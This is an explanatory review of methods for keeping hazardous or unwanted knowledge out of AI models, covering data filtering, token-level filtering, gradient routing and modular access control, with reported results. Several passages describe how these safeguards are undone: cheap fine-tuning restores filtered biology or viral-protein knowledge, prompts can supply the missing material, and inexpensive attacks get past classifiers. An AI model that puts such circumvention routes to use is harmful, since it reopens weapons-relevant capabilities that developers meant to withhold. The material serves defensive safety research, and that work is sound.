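Like language models, image models can reconstruct an erased target from its parts. For example, a model that has had dogs erased can still draw one from a description. But an image model produces the picture through a fixed series of denoising steps, while a language model can write down an intermediate conclusion and reason from it. A language model therefore has many more ways to recover erased knowledge, and testing it with a list of paraphrased prompts covers only a small fraction of them.

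A developer has to define hazardous knowledge with a collection of texts because, unlike a celebrity, it has no single name that an edit can redirect. There is also no obvious output to replace it with. A confident wrong answer could mislead a legitimate researcher, and gibberish or a refusal reveals what the developer tried to remove.

Counting correct answers to WMDP questions is also a less direct measure of harm than counting explicit pictures. If the aim is to stop a model producing explicit pictures, each one that a detector finds is a failure in itself. But a correct answer to one WMDP question does almost no harm, and the danger depends on what else the user knows and can do.

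Access to the weights matters in both cases, but the potential harm is greater here. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that a company runs on its own servers, where users can't freely retrain them. They suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. Suppression may be useful in that setting, provided it withstands unusual prompts and any fine-tuning the company allows. If anyone can download the weights, one person who restores the knowledge can share the restored model with everyone else.

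## Filtering training data and choosing what to target

In principle, filtering the training data prevents unwanted concepts from returning, because a model can't recover something it never learned. The developer scores every document or picture for unwanted material, discards those above a threshold and trains a new model on the rest. The main difficulties are finding the material among hundreds of millions of documents and keeping as much as possible of what else a model could learn from them.

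### Explicit pictures and Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the company used LAION's detector to remove adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which LAION had compiled. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that no critic could explain why a model should contain both explicit content and images of children. A model can combine things it has learned separately, so leaving one of them out of the training data is a way to prevent abuse imagery.

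The filter was only partly effective. In the comparison by Gandikota and colleagues, a detector flagged 48 per cent fewer images from version 2.0 than from version 1.4. Some edits to finished models have reduced the number of flagged images by a larger percentage on the same set of prompts. Microsoft's catalogue page for version 2.1 also describes the filter as a partial mitigation.

Even the 48 per cent may not be entirely due to the filter. Version 2 was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating living artists, although Stability AI had not filtered out the artists. Fortune (2022) reported that the cause was a change in how the model encodes prompts. That change could also have made some explicit prompts less effective, and nobody seems to have trained two versions that differed only in the filter.

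The company used a less restrictive filter for version 2.1, released in December 2022. Mostaque also pointed out that users could fine-tune version 2 on explicit pictures.

For styles, a cleaner experiment suggests that such fine-tuning is easy. *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained an image model only on photographs, with no paintings. It then trained a small add-on module on a few works by one artist, and the model could apply that artist's style to new pictures. A filter can therefore keep a style out of the released model, but it doesn't stop anyone with a few paintings in that style from adding it.

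### Filtering biology out of a language model

The most thorough public test on text is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that knew little about the biology related to weapons but was otherwise normal. Their filter had three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers and checked each term again, which left a blocklist of 6,178.
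2. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those that scored above a threshold.

A stricter version skipped the third step and discarded every document that contained two or more terms. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but only 44 per cent of what it caught was relevant, so the strict filter also discards a lot of harmless biology. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

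The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They replaced the text they filtered out so that every model saw the same amount. Training had a main stage and a short final stage with more scientific text, and the filters could differ between the two. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the first column, the team dropped 405 WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options.

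| Filter in main stage, final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist, blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier, classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Classifier, blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

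Guessing would score 25 per cent. Filtering removed at least 84 per cent of the unfiltered model's margin above chance when the options were hidden, but only 35 to 50 per cent in the multiple-choice test. RMU usually lowers multiple-choice scores more than filtering does, but the effect of filtering lasts longer.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers they had filtered out. They report that the models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text.

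Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is not much protection in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. But an attacker doesn't need the questions, and the papers used for fine-tuning came from PubMed, a public database, though text on the most dangerous procedures should be harder to find.

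Filtering also fails if the missing information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the right abstract, filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the models held up when fine-tuning was combined with supplied abstracts. But if a search tool can find the abstract, a person could too, so the model may add little.

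The researchers also tried training on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to replace than missing information. This didn't clearly help, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text gave the models enough familiarity with the subject to improve their guesses.

### Filtering single words and whole families of proteins

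A hazardous passage may be a few lines in an otherwise useful document, so Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the context, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

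They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, the slowdown is 30. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents gave a slowdown of about 30 and replacing tokens gave one of over 7,000. The models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than usual on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token replacement as after RMU.

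Models trained with token replacement, which is meant to keep them from learning medicine, can still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, they refused about twice as often as the ordinary model and still answered other questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because models can easily tell text they have trained on from text they haven't. The models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't set different rules for each branch.

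Proteins are an even clearer case, because databases record which ones come from viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Such models learn to fill in missing parts of a protein sequence, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their predictions of other sequences. Like token filtering, it had a larger effect on larger models.

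But in the largest model, filtering clearly reduced the accuracy of mutation predictions only for retroviruses, and hardly changed it for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored performance on viral proteins for at most about $80 in computing time. Perfect labels therefore don't make the effects of filtering permanent when the missing data is public.

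### Confining a concept to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering requires a decision about every document before training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that makes mistakes in these decisions less harmful. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject, steers what the model learns about it into that part, and deletes that part after training.

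*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method that Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement. As in their experiment, documents on the unwanted subject train only the reserved parameters, and the model trains on some clearly unrelated documents with those parameters switched off, which prepares it to work without them. Documents with an uncertain label train the whole network. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The original version of the method blocked gradients at the activations, which disrupted learning in other layers and still let some unwanted knowledge into the rest of the network, so SGTM blocks them at the parameters instead.

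The two approaches differ most when a classifier misses an unwanted document. A filtered model learns from that document as it would from any other. With SGTM, the reserved parameters already specialise in the subject, so the missed document mainly changes them, an effect researchers call absorption. Deleting those parameters then removes most of what the model learned from the document.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

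$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx0.007$$

Leakage is 1 by definition for filtering. With the alternative method, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 in the largest model tested, which had 64 million parameters, even when 40 per cent of the Spanish data was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

Absorption doesn't help with the opposite mistake, when the classifier flags a harmless document. A filter discards the document, while SGTM stores its information in parameters that the developer will delete. Either way, the released model lacks most of that information.

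In tests on Wikipedia text, the team compared SGTM with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a wide one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the wide one. It needed about 5 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability. But its removal wasn't much more durable than the filters'. Fine-tuning restored the biology knowledge after 92 million tokens of biology text with SGTM or the wide filter, 85 million with the narrow filter and 13 million with RMU.

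*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the training data had no labels, the model without a given module predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent. With complete labels, filtering and removing modules worked about equally well.

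Roland and colleagues used models with up to 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports gradient routing in models with up to 32 billion, but it targeted unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Roland and colleagues also warn that entanglement limits their method, as it does others.

### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

Several developers say they filter hazardous data, but few report how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None of the documents that did so explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

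In the most detailed account, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, a loss of a third of the margin above chance. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the result is hard to extend to stronger models, and the team didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

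A classifier that scores well on artificial documents won't necessarily filter real data well, probably because artificial documents are tidier than the web. A large model given written instructions was the best at separating harmful from harmless documents in a test set generated by a language model. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. A smaller classifier trained on labelled examples worked better on its own.

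### How much a filter has to catch

A simple inequality shows why the share of documents a filter catches isn't enough to judge it. Suppose $N$ items in the training data show a concept, the filter catches a share $r$ of them, and a model needs $T$ items to learn it. The filter can keep the concept out only if

$$(1-r)N<T$$

Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs about 112 images to imitate a classical artist. Its training data has about 213,000 images for Van Gogh, so a filter would have to catch 99.95 per cent of them to get below that threshold. For a celebrity with 5,000 images and a threshold of 364, catching 93 per cent would be enough. With gradient routing, each missed image counts as only a fraction of an image, and that fraction is the leakage. If the leakage of 0.02 also applied to images, which nobody has tested, catching 97.4 per cent of the Van Gogh images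 would be enough.

These figures are rough, and $T$ could fall as models get better at learning from few examples. So far, filtering has become more effective as models have grown, but Rathi and Radford think this could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses.

Whether a filter can reach a high $r$ depends on how recognisable the concept is. A filter can identify a virus's protein by its label in a database, but it may miss a person's name if a caption spells it in an unexpected way. The word "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security, so the filter needs the rest of the sentence to tell which is meant.

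How much useful knowledge a model loses through filtering depends on what else it would have learned from the discarded text. Hazardous and harmless technical text often share vocabulary, and *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models also represent the two in similar ways until the deeper layers. A filter can avoid some of this overlap by using the context of a whole document, but if a fact has both hazardous and harmless uses, removing it affects both.

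Even a perfect filter may fail if the model can assemble the concept from permitted parts. If a developer deleted every picture of a dog in Van Gogh's style, a model that had learned about dogs and Van Gogh separately could still draw one. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove every picture of a dog or every Van Gogh. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the same problem for dangerous abilities as an open question, and notes that language models can infer general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data.

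### Comparing five targets

The table applies these three properties to five possible targets. The entries are judgements based on the experiments described so far.

| Target | Can a filter recognise it? | Does the same material teach wanted things? | Can a model assemble it from other parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's face | Usually, if the caption has the name | Very little | Rarely |
| One painter's style | Usually, if the caption has the name | Some, including similar styles | Partly |
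| Explicit content | Nudity fairly well, violence and horror less so | Some anatomy, art and news | Partly |
| A narrow hazardous procedure | Often poorly | A lot | Possibly, from general science |
| A whole scientific field | Well | Almost everything in the field | Less easily, since the parts go too |

For one person's face, it is sensible to edit the trained model, because UCE quickly and permanently blocks the name, though it somewhat degrades similar faces. The face may still be in the weights, so guaranteeing its removal would require filtering the training data and retraining the model. Retraining for every request is impractical, but a developer could collect requests and leave all those people out of the next model's training data. No published test seems to have measured how well that works.

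A painter's style is similar, except that detailed descriptions bring it back more often and some edits damage other painters' styles. Filtering would stop the original model from producing the style, which may be what the painter wants, but *Opt-In Art* suggests that it is poor protection against a determined imitator. That experiment left out all paintings, so it is unknown whether leaving out one painter works when hundreds of similar ones remain.

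The case for filtering explicit content is stronger because the harm is serious, a detector can find much of the content, and edits to finished models are inconsistent. Stable Diffusion 2 shows that a filter alone leaves a lot behind, so it makes sense to also edit the model and check the finished images. A filter for nudity alone would also be easier to define than one for everything offensive. The main drawback is that filtering requires a full training run, and it also removes some art and medical pictures. The field lacks a controlled experiment that separates the filter's effect from that of other changes.

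A narrow hazardous procedure takes up little of the training data. This small $N$ helps, but the few documents may look much like ordinary laboratory work, and the model may be able to reconstruct the steps without them. *Open Technical Problems* concludes from existing work that filtering niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards. Developers can still remove explicit instructions with little downside, but to do more they would probably have to remove some of the surrounding science as well. Public experiments use safer substitutes, so there is no direct evidence about the procedures that matter most.

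The evidence for filtering is strongest when the target is a whole scientific field. Filtering worked to a useful degree for weapons-related biology, medicine and viral proteins, and *Open Technical Problems* reaches the same conclusion about whole domains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because exact facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests almost anywhere in its training data.

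This reverses the pattern for editing finished models, where a narrow target such as a name is easiest because an edit needs an exact target. A filter can be imprecise if it removes all closely related material, but a virologist then can't use the model for virology. Researchers also haven't proved that the results hold for models much larger than 7 billion parameters, or that lower scores on text and exam questions mean a model would help an attacker less.

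### Access controls and output filters

When removing an ability would have too many drawbacks or can't be complete, a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can control who uses that ability. In the system by Roland and colleagues, the company could switch on the virology module for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The system needed one training run, while filtering would have needed five to cover the same combinations of subjects.

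Filtering offers another way to limit sensitive knowledge to trusted users, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the model a database of sensitive research only when it works for those users. The model's ability to use such information weakens filtering in an open model but is useful when the company controls the database.

Classifiers can also check requests and answers. Anthropic developed one for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency couldn't share classified information and the company had to protect users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. A classifier works better than erasure for a narrow procedure because it can block a dangerous request and leave the underlying science available. It can also use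 the rest of the conversation to infer what the user wants.

These controls fail too. Rathi and Radford cite inexpensive attacks that get past such classifiers, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted some attacks better than either alone. A filtered model might also be easier for a classifier to monitor, because it would have to reason at length about a subject it has had little training on, which gives the classifier more text to examine.

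None of this protects a model that anyone can download. A developer can limit an open model only before release, by filtering its training data, deleting a module or withholding the weights.
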